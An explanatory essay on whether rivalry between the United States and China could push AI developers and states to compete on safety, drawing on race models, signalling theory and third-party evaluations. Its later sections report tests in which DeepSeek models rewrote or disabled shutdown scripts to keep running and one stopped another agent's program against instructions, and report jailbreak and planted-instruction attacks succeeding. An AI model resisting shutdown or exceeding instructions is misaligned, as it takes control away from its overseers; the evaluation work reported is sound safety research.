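# Whether rivalry between states can produce a race to the top on AI safety

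## What a race to the top between states would be

A race to the top is competition in which each side gains by being safer than its rival, so safety rises on all sides. When states compete over artificial intelligence (AI), people usually expect a race to the bottom, in which each side gains by spending less on safety than its rival, and safety falls. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) observes that these two countries build the most advanced systems and that each sees AI as critical to the contest between them. While one side spends time testing a model, the other can pull ahead. American politicians make this argument openly. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples, including Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, without loading European-style rules onto developers.

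The same rivalry could in principle improve AI safety. A government or company might win customers, partners or a say in the rules because its AI is safer, and its rival might then have to match it on safety.

In this debate, "safety" covers problems ranging from offensive chatbot answers to the end of civilization. The worst dangers are called catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large harm, such as those from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Both terms are mostly used about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

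### From corporate law to AI companies

The term "race to the top" comes from debates over American corporate law. A company in the United States can register in a state where it does little business, and states want the registrations. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in the Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, described the result as a race of laxity, in which states loosened their rules to attract companies. William Cary later made a case against Delaware in the *Yale Law Journal*. Defenders of this competition replied that it was a race to the top, because companies would choose the legal systems that worked best. By "top" they meant efficient rules, which could well be lax. The use of "top" to mean stricter protection comes more from research on consumer and environmental rules, such as David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995), and from cases like the spread of California's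 environmental standards to other states.

AI companies use the phrase in the stricter sense. In September 2023, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a safety framework, meaning a developer's written rules for which risks it tests and when it will hold back a model. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it had hoped for a race to the top in which it would announce its rules, other developers would feel pressure to publish similar ones, and the shared practice would become a voluntary standard or inform legislation (Anthropic 2026).

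Anthropic says that some of what it hoped for happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union (EU) later began to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. This sequence is consistent with Anthropic's account but doesn't show how much of the later activity its example caused. Other hopes failed, as governments moved slowly and politics turned toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic responded by separating what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections" would set the pace. GovAI worried that competitors would treat the revision as an excuse to weaken their own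 commitments.

Restraint alone does not make a race to the top, because it must also bring a gain that competitors want to match. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial costs. It did not stop OpenAI's release and, whatever it did for safety, it brought no gain that a competitor would want to match.

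### Companies and states

Nearly all of this competition took place between companies, mostly American ones. If OpenAI tests its models harder because Anthropic does, competition has raised safety, but China has played no part in it. Companies within one country can race to the top even while governments weaken their safety rules to compete with each other. Anthropic hoped for a race to the top among developers, but it urges countries to harmonize their AI regulations "to avoid a race to the bottom."

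Rivalry between states overlaps with rivalry between companies, because companies build the systems over which states compete. A Chinese developer that publishes safety tests to win European customers from an American one takes part in both. But states can also do things that no company can.

A state can legislate. Over four years, China has built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, with technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. Sheehan calls these the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world, and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. The US federal government has moved the other way. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on basic safety reporting soon after taking office, which left much of the American lawmaking on frontier AI to states such as California and New York.

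A government is also a large customer, so it can make safety a condition of purchase or choose not to. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users' goals. Export policy gives a state influence over its rival as well as its own firms. American controls on advanced chips leave Chinese researchers with far less computing power, and the United States could also use the controls in bargaining. Sheehan advises against trading chips for Chinese promises on safety, arguing that a grudging concession would not produce real safety work.

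Some states have set up bodies to carry out third-party evaluations, in which someone other than a model's developer designs and runs the tests. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release but before its weights were due to be published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. So one state's officials can already test a rival's product without the rival's permission, at least to measure its capabilities.

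Diplomacy has so far produced less. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The two leaders discussed AI again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump said there that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

### The competitors in December 2026

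The United States and China compete at the frontier, and the American lead is between three and seven months, depending on the measure. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data up to about the start of 2026. More recent figures show a smaller gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when the model went on sale in October, only Anthropic's Claude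 Opus 5.5 outscored it on another widely used index. These comparisons exclude models that companies keep for internal use. The gap is larger in hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, six to seven months behind. The gap is larger still in computing power. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The EU has no frontier developer and competes mainly through its rules and its market.

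### What safety might earn

The prize is what a state or company expects to gain by being ahead in AI capability. Arbel and Tokson doubt that whoever arrives first would control everything afterwards. If that were the prize, no reward for safety could compare with it. They see no finish line, because knowledge spreads. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in September 2024 that a new kind of "reasoning" system worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its own four months later. They add that users care about cost, speed and reliability, and do not always choose the most capable model. Their argument is weaker for AI that improves itself, where a small lead might compound. They expect diminishing returns there, but that is a forecast. If they are broadly right, the contest has several dimensions, and safety can be one of them.

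A state or its companies might then profit from safety in four ways: through sales abroad, influence over rules, reputation, and allies or standing.

Sales are the most direct way for rivalry between states to improve safety. A foreign bank or ministry picks the supplier it trusts, and the losing supplier sees why it lost and improves its product. But buyers want other things too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating the spread of Chinese open-weight models through the American economy, found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. Safety was not on that list, and a safer product would have to win buyers despite its higher price.

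Influence over other countries' rules comes more slowly. A state that has already written workable safety rules can offer them as a model when other governments want one, and its own companies already comply while foreign competitors still have to adjust. The best-known example is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies adopt them everywhere or other states copy them. The White House's AI Action Plan instead predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, which would make influence depend on size.

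Regulators, investors and the public treat developers they consider careful differently from those they consider reckless, and a whole country can acquire either reputation. Thorbecke remarks that some American circles see Beijing itself as the AI safety risk. Chinese companies selling abroad face that judgment whether or not they deserve it, which gives them a motive to dispel it.

The gain in allies or standing goes to governments. A state that can test models competently has something to offer partners, as Britain did in the joint examination of Kimi K3, and partners may prefer to build on technology from a country whose safeguards they trust. Standing also includes taking part in discussions between governments about AI safety. UK AISI reported that an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice.

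None of these rewards can work for long unless the safety is demonstrable, meaning that outsiders can check it without relying on the developer's word. If a buyer or an ally cannot tell a careful developer from a boastful one, a developer can earn the same rewards with less effort by exaggerating its safety.

### Three tests for the evidence

Safety can improve in two rival countries without any race to the top between them. Sheehan expects something like this at best. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel," Washington and Beijing each reduce the risks because their own security requires it, whatever the other does, and exchange some knowledge along the way. That would be welcome, and rivalry would deserve no credit for it. Evidence for a race to the top between states therefore has to answer three questions:

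1. Did safety rise beyond what domestic reasons would have produced?
2. Was rivalry between states the cause?
3. Does the gain concern catastrophic risk, and not only content, privacy or data security?

A recent change in China shows how hard the questions are. An analysis that Thorbecke cites found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Then, in the autumn, Tencent published an 81-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) that included independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

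Domestic reasons could explain much of this. Chinese officials had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and companies that expect a law often prepare for it. The Communist Party would not want autonomous machines to threaten its power even if it had no American rival. Stronger evidence of a race to the top would be a measure aimed at foreigners that no domestic authority had requested, such as better safeguards in a product's export version.

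Even a measure that goes beyond domestic need may have some cause other than rivalry between states. Tencent competes with Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as with OpenAI. Chinese policymakers also readily borrow American ideas, by Sheehan's account, but friendly states borrow from each other too. Thorbecke suggests that Chinese safety research weakens the American argument that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. If so, American safety would improve because the rivalry had eased a little, which is closer to reassurance than to competition. To credit rivalry, one would want evidence that a government or company acted because the other side's better safety record was putting it at a disadvantage, or was about to.

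Whether a measure addresses catastrophic risk matters because the incentives differ from those for other harms. Harm from a privacy breach falls largely on the user, who has reason to pay for protection, and harmful content worries the government of the country where it circulates. An AI system that escapes control endangers everyone, whichever side built it. A customer who paid extra for a careful developer's model is no better protected than a neighbor who bought a cheaper one. Much of China's regulation, which covers online information, labels for AI-generated material and companion chatbots, is therefore little evidence of a race to the top on catastrophic risk, however strict it is. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Beijing released in September 2026, is more relevant because it explicitly adds loss of control, though it is a policy document and not yet a working safeguard.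 Some measures are borderline. Protecting a model's weights from theft is a form of data security, but it also bears on catastrophic risk, because a thief who obtained a frontier model's weights could strip out its safeguards against helping to build weapons.

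## When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

Researchers have used game theory to study whether rivals will be careful, modeling each side as doing what serves it best given what the other does. Most of these models end in a race to the bottom on safety. But the outcome depends heavily on what the modelers count as a gain, and hardly any count winning customers who prefer the safer product.

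### The size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much later work builds on, in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between it and the winner. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care which of them succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

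If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader always wins, and its safety follows a simple rule, up to a maximum of 1:

safety of the winner = capability lead over the second team ÷ enmity

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the second team gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it gets 0.5 whenever the leader succeeds, which happens 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is also 0.2. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.4, and its expected payoff of almost 0.4 would beat the 0.3 it would get by losing. The size of the lead therefore limits how safe the leader can be without giving the second team a reason to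 overtake. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be perfectly safe. Nobody can put the American lead of three to seven months into this formula, because the formula's units don't correspond to months.

Anything that makes losing less bad has the same effect as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every competitor to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the teams in the example pledge half the prize and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Between states, any arrangement that let the loser share in the benefits would have the same effect.

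Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a 75% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 83% if both teams know both. This finding is about information on capability, and doesn't cover a case where outsiders could see only how safe each developer was. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a system card that shows how careful a company has been also shows its rivals how far it has progressed.

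### Near prizes and distant ones

The teams in that model choose only once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) extends the race over many rounds. In its standard case, two developers split a market worth 4 in each round. A safe developer pays 1 for its precautions. An unsafe one pays nothing, moves 1.5 times as fast and takes a correspondingly larger share of the market. Whoever finishes first also gets a large prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Outsiders may also discover that it is unsafe, in which case nobody uses its product that round and a safe rival gets the whole market. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more, so the model shows which strategies spread.

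In these models, the chance that an unsafe developer is detected comes closest to rewarding visible safety, and its effect can be strong. If we ignore setbacks and the final prize, a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 per round when detection is impossible, while the unsafe one earns 2.4. With a 50% chance of detection, the safe developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 1.2. They earn the same when the chance of detection is 37.5%.

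These earnings matter less the nearer the final prize is. With 100 rounds and a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than a market of 4, and the chance of detection drops out of the formula. Unsafe development then spreads unless the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of the unsafe developer. When s is 1.5, that threshold is 78%. But the developers would all do better by being safe once the chance is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%, so between 33% and 78% unsafe development spreads even though it leaves them all worse off. With a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and safe development spreads if detection or a setback is likely enough.

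Some of the model's assumptions fit catastrophic risk poorly. In the main version, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. When Han and colleagues let setbacks hurt the other developers too, the results stayed the same for races where the prize was near, but risky development became more attractive in long races. They also count caution as a loss to society when setbacks are unlikely and the race is long.

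### The state that is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from GovAI, models two states instead of a field of teams. Each state gradually learns more about a dangerous technology. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and deploy it without risk, but its rival may have won by then.

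A state's position in the race affects how much risk it takes. A state that is far behind has little to gain from a gamble and tends to hold back. When enmity is high, the danger comes from a state that is somewhat behind but has technology good enough to win if it takes the risk. It deploys what it has before it knows how to do so safely, and the leader may then hurry to finish first. If that state caught up, it could achieve as much with less risk, and the race would become safer. When enmity is moderate, however, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. Chinese developers, a few months behind and with far less computing power, look more like the capable state that is somewhat behind than the one that is far behind. How much danger follows depends on enmity, which nobody has measured.

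Better safety techniques can also increase the danger. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version as long as its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above that, the state that is behind holds off deploying it, and above about 20% the leader does too. An improvement that lowered the chance from just above 17% to just below it would therefore raise the overall danger, because more states would take the risk. Larger improvements do help. More enmity never makes the race safer. The main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, so states may cut corners even when they would bear all the damage themselves.

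### The contest and the shared hazard

However, a danger that one side creates and all sides bear, called a shared hazard, gives each side a reason to go too fast even when being first earns nothing extra. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this reason from the contest for the prize. It models three companies in one country, though both forces also act on states. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

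Only the 69 months and the 6% are results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose that speed.

To separate the sources of the pressure to race, Gan asked how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common limit, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for what the company loses by waiting. A racing company requires a cut of 8.3 points. The shared hazard accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The contest accounts for another 7.5 points, because a company that waits is more likely to lose the prize.

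These figures make the shared hazard look less important than it is, because the two forces multiply each other. The chance of catastrophe would be 12% without the contest, and 33% with the contest if each company counted all the danger it creates. The contest accounts for 91% or 39% of the extra risk from racing, depending on which force is removed first, and the average is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest is a large part of the problem in every version, but its share depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

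The race would be much less risky if it were less decisive. If arriving early mattered half as much, the companies would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. A single careful company would help less. If it nearly stopped its capability research, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. Extra safety work would also help, but the companies would race faster in response, losing part of the benefit. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall only to 54%. The White House accord of September 2026 lets each company choose how much capability research it does, so Gan expects it not to slow the race, even if its audits lower the risk.

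### An experiment with human players

Real people do not always behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development and then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

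The winner could still lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the group with the 10% maximum and 56% of the time in each of the other two.

Neither of the preregistered predictions came true. Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than players facing 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis, and it is weak. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another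 (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates were in the opposite direction.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading this as cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. Still, it suggests that people match each other, which can raise safety as well as lower it. A race to the top needs a rival who responds to more safety with more safety. The experiment gave players little reason to start one, though, because being careful lowered their risk of losing everything but brought no payment from customers.

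### Adding customers who notice

Almost none of the models includes a reward for visible safety. In those of Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues, a side gains only by winning or by avoiding disaster. Gan leaves out revenue from customers and holds each company's safety effort constant. Han and colleagues come closest to including such a reward, with a market that abandons a developer caught being unsafe. The models therefore show how a prize can lower safety, but they cannot show that a reward for visible safety would fail to raise it again.

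The following example, whose numbers are invented, adds such a reward. Two states each choose high or low safety. Customers and allies who prefer the safer state are worth M in total. If the states choose differently, there is a chance q that outsiders can tell which is safer, and then the safer state gets all of M. Otherwise, the states split M equally. High safety is therefore worth an extra qM/2 whatever the rival chooses. Against a low-safety rival, it adds a chance q of winning the other half of M, and against a high-safety rival, it removes a chance q of losing one's own half.

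A careful state also avoids some harm to itself, h. In return it pays a cost, c, and gives up some chance of leading, d. Leading is worth the prize, V. High safety pays if

qM/2 + h > dV + c

If M is 100, q is 0.8, h is 0, d is 0.1 and c is 10, the left side is 40. With a prize worth 200, the right side is 30, so high safety is the better choice. The right side rises to 110 if the prize is worth 1,000, and high safety is then the worse choice. The table gives each state's total in both cases, assuming that two states that make the same choice are equally likely to lead.

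| Prize | Own choice | Total if the rival chooses high | Total if the rival chooses low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | High | 140 | 160 |
| 200 | Low | 130 | 150 |
| 1,000 | High | 540 | 480 |
| 1,000 | Low | 610 | 550 |

With the smaller prize, each state does better with high safety whatever its rival does, so competition produces a race to the top. Yet each ends up with 140, when each would have had 150 if neither had chosen high safety. They split the customers equally in both cases, but here each has also spent money on precautions. The benefit goes to the customers and to everyone else an unsafe system could have hurt. Governments in this position might prefer to end the competition.

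With the larger prize, both states choose low safety, and better information can't change that. Even if outsiders could always tell which side was safer, the reward would be only 50. The customers and allies would have to be worth more than 275 to change the result. With the smaller prize, the result depends on visibility, because high safety is the better choice only if q is above 0.6. How well outsiders can judge safety determines q, and the strength of foreign demand for safer AI largely determines M.

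The shared hazard enters through h. Suppose the prize is 1,000, and each state's precautions would prevent 120 of expected harm, half to that state and half to its rival. Then h is 60 and the left side is 100, so high safety still isn't worthwhile for a state acting alone. If both states took precautions, each would avoid 120 of harm at a cost of 10, and neither would lose any chance of leading.

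The chance of leading that a state gives up, d, depends on how long its precautions take. If the contest is as strong as Gan assumed, a delay of five to six months would reduce a state's chance of leading an evenly matched rival from 50% to 40%, which is the d of 0.1 in the example. A one-month delay would reduce it by only about two percentage points. High safety would then have the higher payoff even with a prize of 1,000, at 40 against 29. Gan chose the contest's strength to make the companies race and did not measure it, so these figures are only a guide. But they suggest that competition is more likely to lead to a month of testing than to a year's delay.

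### Whether AI has a finish line

The size of the prize depends on how long a lead lasts. If leading is worth 50 a month, a four-month lead is worth 200 and a twenty-month lead is worth 1,000, the two prizes in the example. A permanent lead could be worth far more. It therefore matters whether AI has a finish line, a point after which the loser can no longer catch up.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line because knowledge spreads. The record so far fits their argument, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. Such a competition resembles the long race described by Han and colleagues, in which the gains from many rounds of ordinary business outweigh the final prize.

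The spread of knowledge also makes caution less risky for the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Gan inferred the 81% from the assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measuring it. But it is plausible that followers slow down as they catch up, which means a leader can delay briefly without necessarily losing its place.

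The best argument that the race has a finish line is that AI may speed up AI research. In Gan's scenario, research becomes ten times as fast over the 18 months, with the same computing power. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. During those last three months, a lead of a few months would be a very large lead in capability, but it still might not decide the race. In one of Gan's calculations, a follower secretly advances while the leader keeps to a 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader, but once the pause ends, the leader still reaches the final milestone first. A temporary lead would therefore decide the race only if a state could use it, for example to gain a military or political advantage, before the other side recovered.

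What governments believe matters as much as whether they are right, because V is what a state expects to gain. A government convinced that the race has a finish line will cut corners to reach it first, even if there isn't one. Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how close very advanced AI is could influence the race. A race without a fixed end could also lead states to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues left such races to later work, but they expected corner-cutting to peak around the point where one side is about to give up.

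The customer rewards that support a race to the top may be weakest when safety matters most. At present, leads are short and customers have alternatives, so the inequality has a fair chance of holding. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, the prize grows, and the danger probably grows with it. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk falls in those last three months.

States would need some other reason to hold back at that stage, most obviously an agreement that each side can check. Gan worked out how long such an agreement could last between two countries that pause capability research, continue safety research and pay to monitor each other. Each country is better off if both pause than if both race, and better off still if it alone breaks the agreement and gets away with it. Monitoring therefore has to catch a cheating country before it overtakes the other. This gets harder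 over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. If the country that is behind cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, but if it cheated after two years, it would need fewer than six. Eventually, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Those numbers include values for survival and control that no evidence supports, so the comparisons are more useful than the date. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Each country benefits when the other can show that it is safe, because it is then less likely to be harmed by the other's accident. But this is cooperation, and neither country gets ahead by being safer. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months without the matched research.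 If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain an agreement.

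## How a state or company can show that its AI is safe

With the smaller prize in the example above, high safety was the better choice only if outsiders had more than a 60% chance of telling which side was safer. Customers can find out in an afternoon how fast an AI model is and what it costs, but not so easily how it would respond to a skilled attacker or to an attempt to shut it down.

The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so those owners stop selling. A careful AI developer that can't prove its AI is safe is in a similar position. Customers pay it no more than they would pay a careless rival, so it never earns back the cost of its precautions.

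### What makes a signal believable

Michael Spence explained in 1973 that sellers can sometimes show their quality by sending a signal that is easier for a good seller to send than for a bad one. Submitting a model to an outside test can be such a signal, because a careless developer is more likely to fail. Any developer can announce that its model is safe, so an announcement doesn't help buyers tell careful developers from careless ones.

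Suppose, with invented numbers again, that passing a test brings in 40 of extra business and that taking it costs 5 in fees and delay. A careful developer that passes 90% of the time can expect to gain 31. A careless one that passes 10% of the time can expect to lose 1, so it doesn't take the test, and customers can trust the developers that do. If the test is easier and the careless developer passes half the time, it can expect to gain 15, so it takes the test too. A customer who first thought that half of all developers were careful should then think that a developer that passes has only a 64% chance of being careful. Raising the cost to 25 would keep the careless developer away again, because it would expect to lose 5, while the careful one would still expect to gain 11. But if both were equally likely to pass, any cost that kept the careless developer away would keep the careful one away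 too.

Expense alone is therefore weak evidence of safety. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. The delay came at some expense to Z.ai, but a careless company could have waited two weeks too, and the warning also advertised the model's abilities. To judge whether the delay had improved safety, outsiders needed to know what Z.ai did during it.

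An independent tester helps because a developer that chooses its own tests can choose flattering ones. In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model performed roughly as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026), the American testing center, chose its tests before seeing any results and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These tests measured capability, but developers have the same incentive to choose flattering tests when they report on safety.

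It also helps if other people can repeat the test, because a tester who skews the results then risks exposure. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI published its settings and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's own scores. But developers can train their models on public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, yet the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders have to take the tester's word for the results, so the tester's independence matters more.

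### A test that the developer paid for

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, to produce the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, quotes Concordia's Cheng Yuan as saying that the independence of third parties "is key in raising trust in evaluation results." Concordia sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in saying this. Even with a fixed fee, Concordia, like a company's auditor, has a reason to please its client, because it may want another contract.

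Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro in five areas: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with the April version, two Chinese rivals (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It ran the tests with and without guardrails, which are extra protections added around a model.

The August version was substantially safer than the April one. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and it might help someone troubleshoot laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

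Other results were worse for DeepSeek. When the model faced a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia also used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the request until the safeguards fail. These lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

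The favorable findings are easier to believe because the report also includes these failures, which a tester eager to please its client would probably have played down. The named comparisons matter for a race to the top because a customer choosing between V4 Pro and GPT 5.6 Sol needs to know which is safer, and a developer whose model does worse learns where to improve. But the report came out more than three months after the version it covered, so early customers had to choose without it.

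A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, reached similar conclusions about another DeepSeek model without taking money, free computing power or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash by Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua University. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In one long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

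The 39% and Concordia's 40% come from different models and tests, so they may be close only by chance. Still, an unpaid tester found the same kind of weakness as a paid one, which is some evidence that payment didn't make the paid tester lenient. Stan reports that Tencent also worked with two outside safety firms, Fangcun and Alice, before releasing its Hy4 model.

### Tests by a rival government

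DeepSeek had no say in its most damaging evaluation. In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US federal standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The American models complied with 8%. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker instead of the user's.

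The same announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." A foreign customer could reasonably treat the announcement as a sales pitch. The tester's employer wanted DeepSeek to do badly, so a bad result is weaker evidence than it would be from a neutral body. The evidence is stronger when testers with other interests find the same weakness, as Concordia did in a later DeepSeek model. The American research group FAR.AI also found it, and called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

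A rival's praise is more convincing than its criticism, because it has no reason to flatter. In July 2026, CAISI, an American agency, reported some favorable results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tested worked on the model. It resisted automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's tests were the best evidence of the model's safety.

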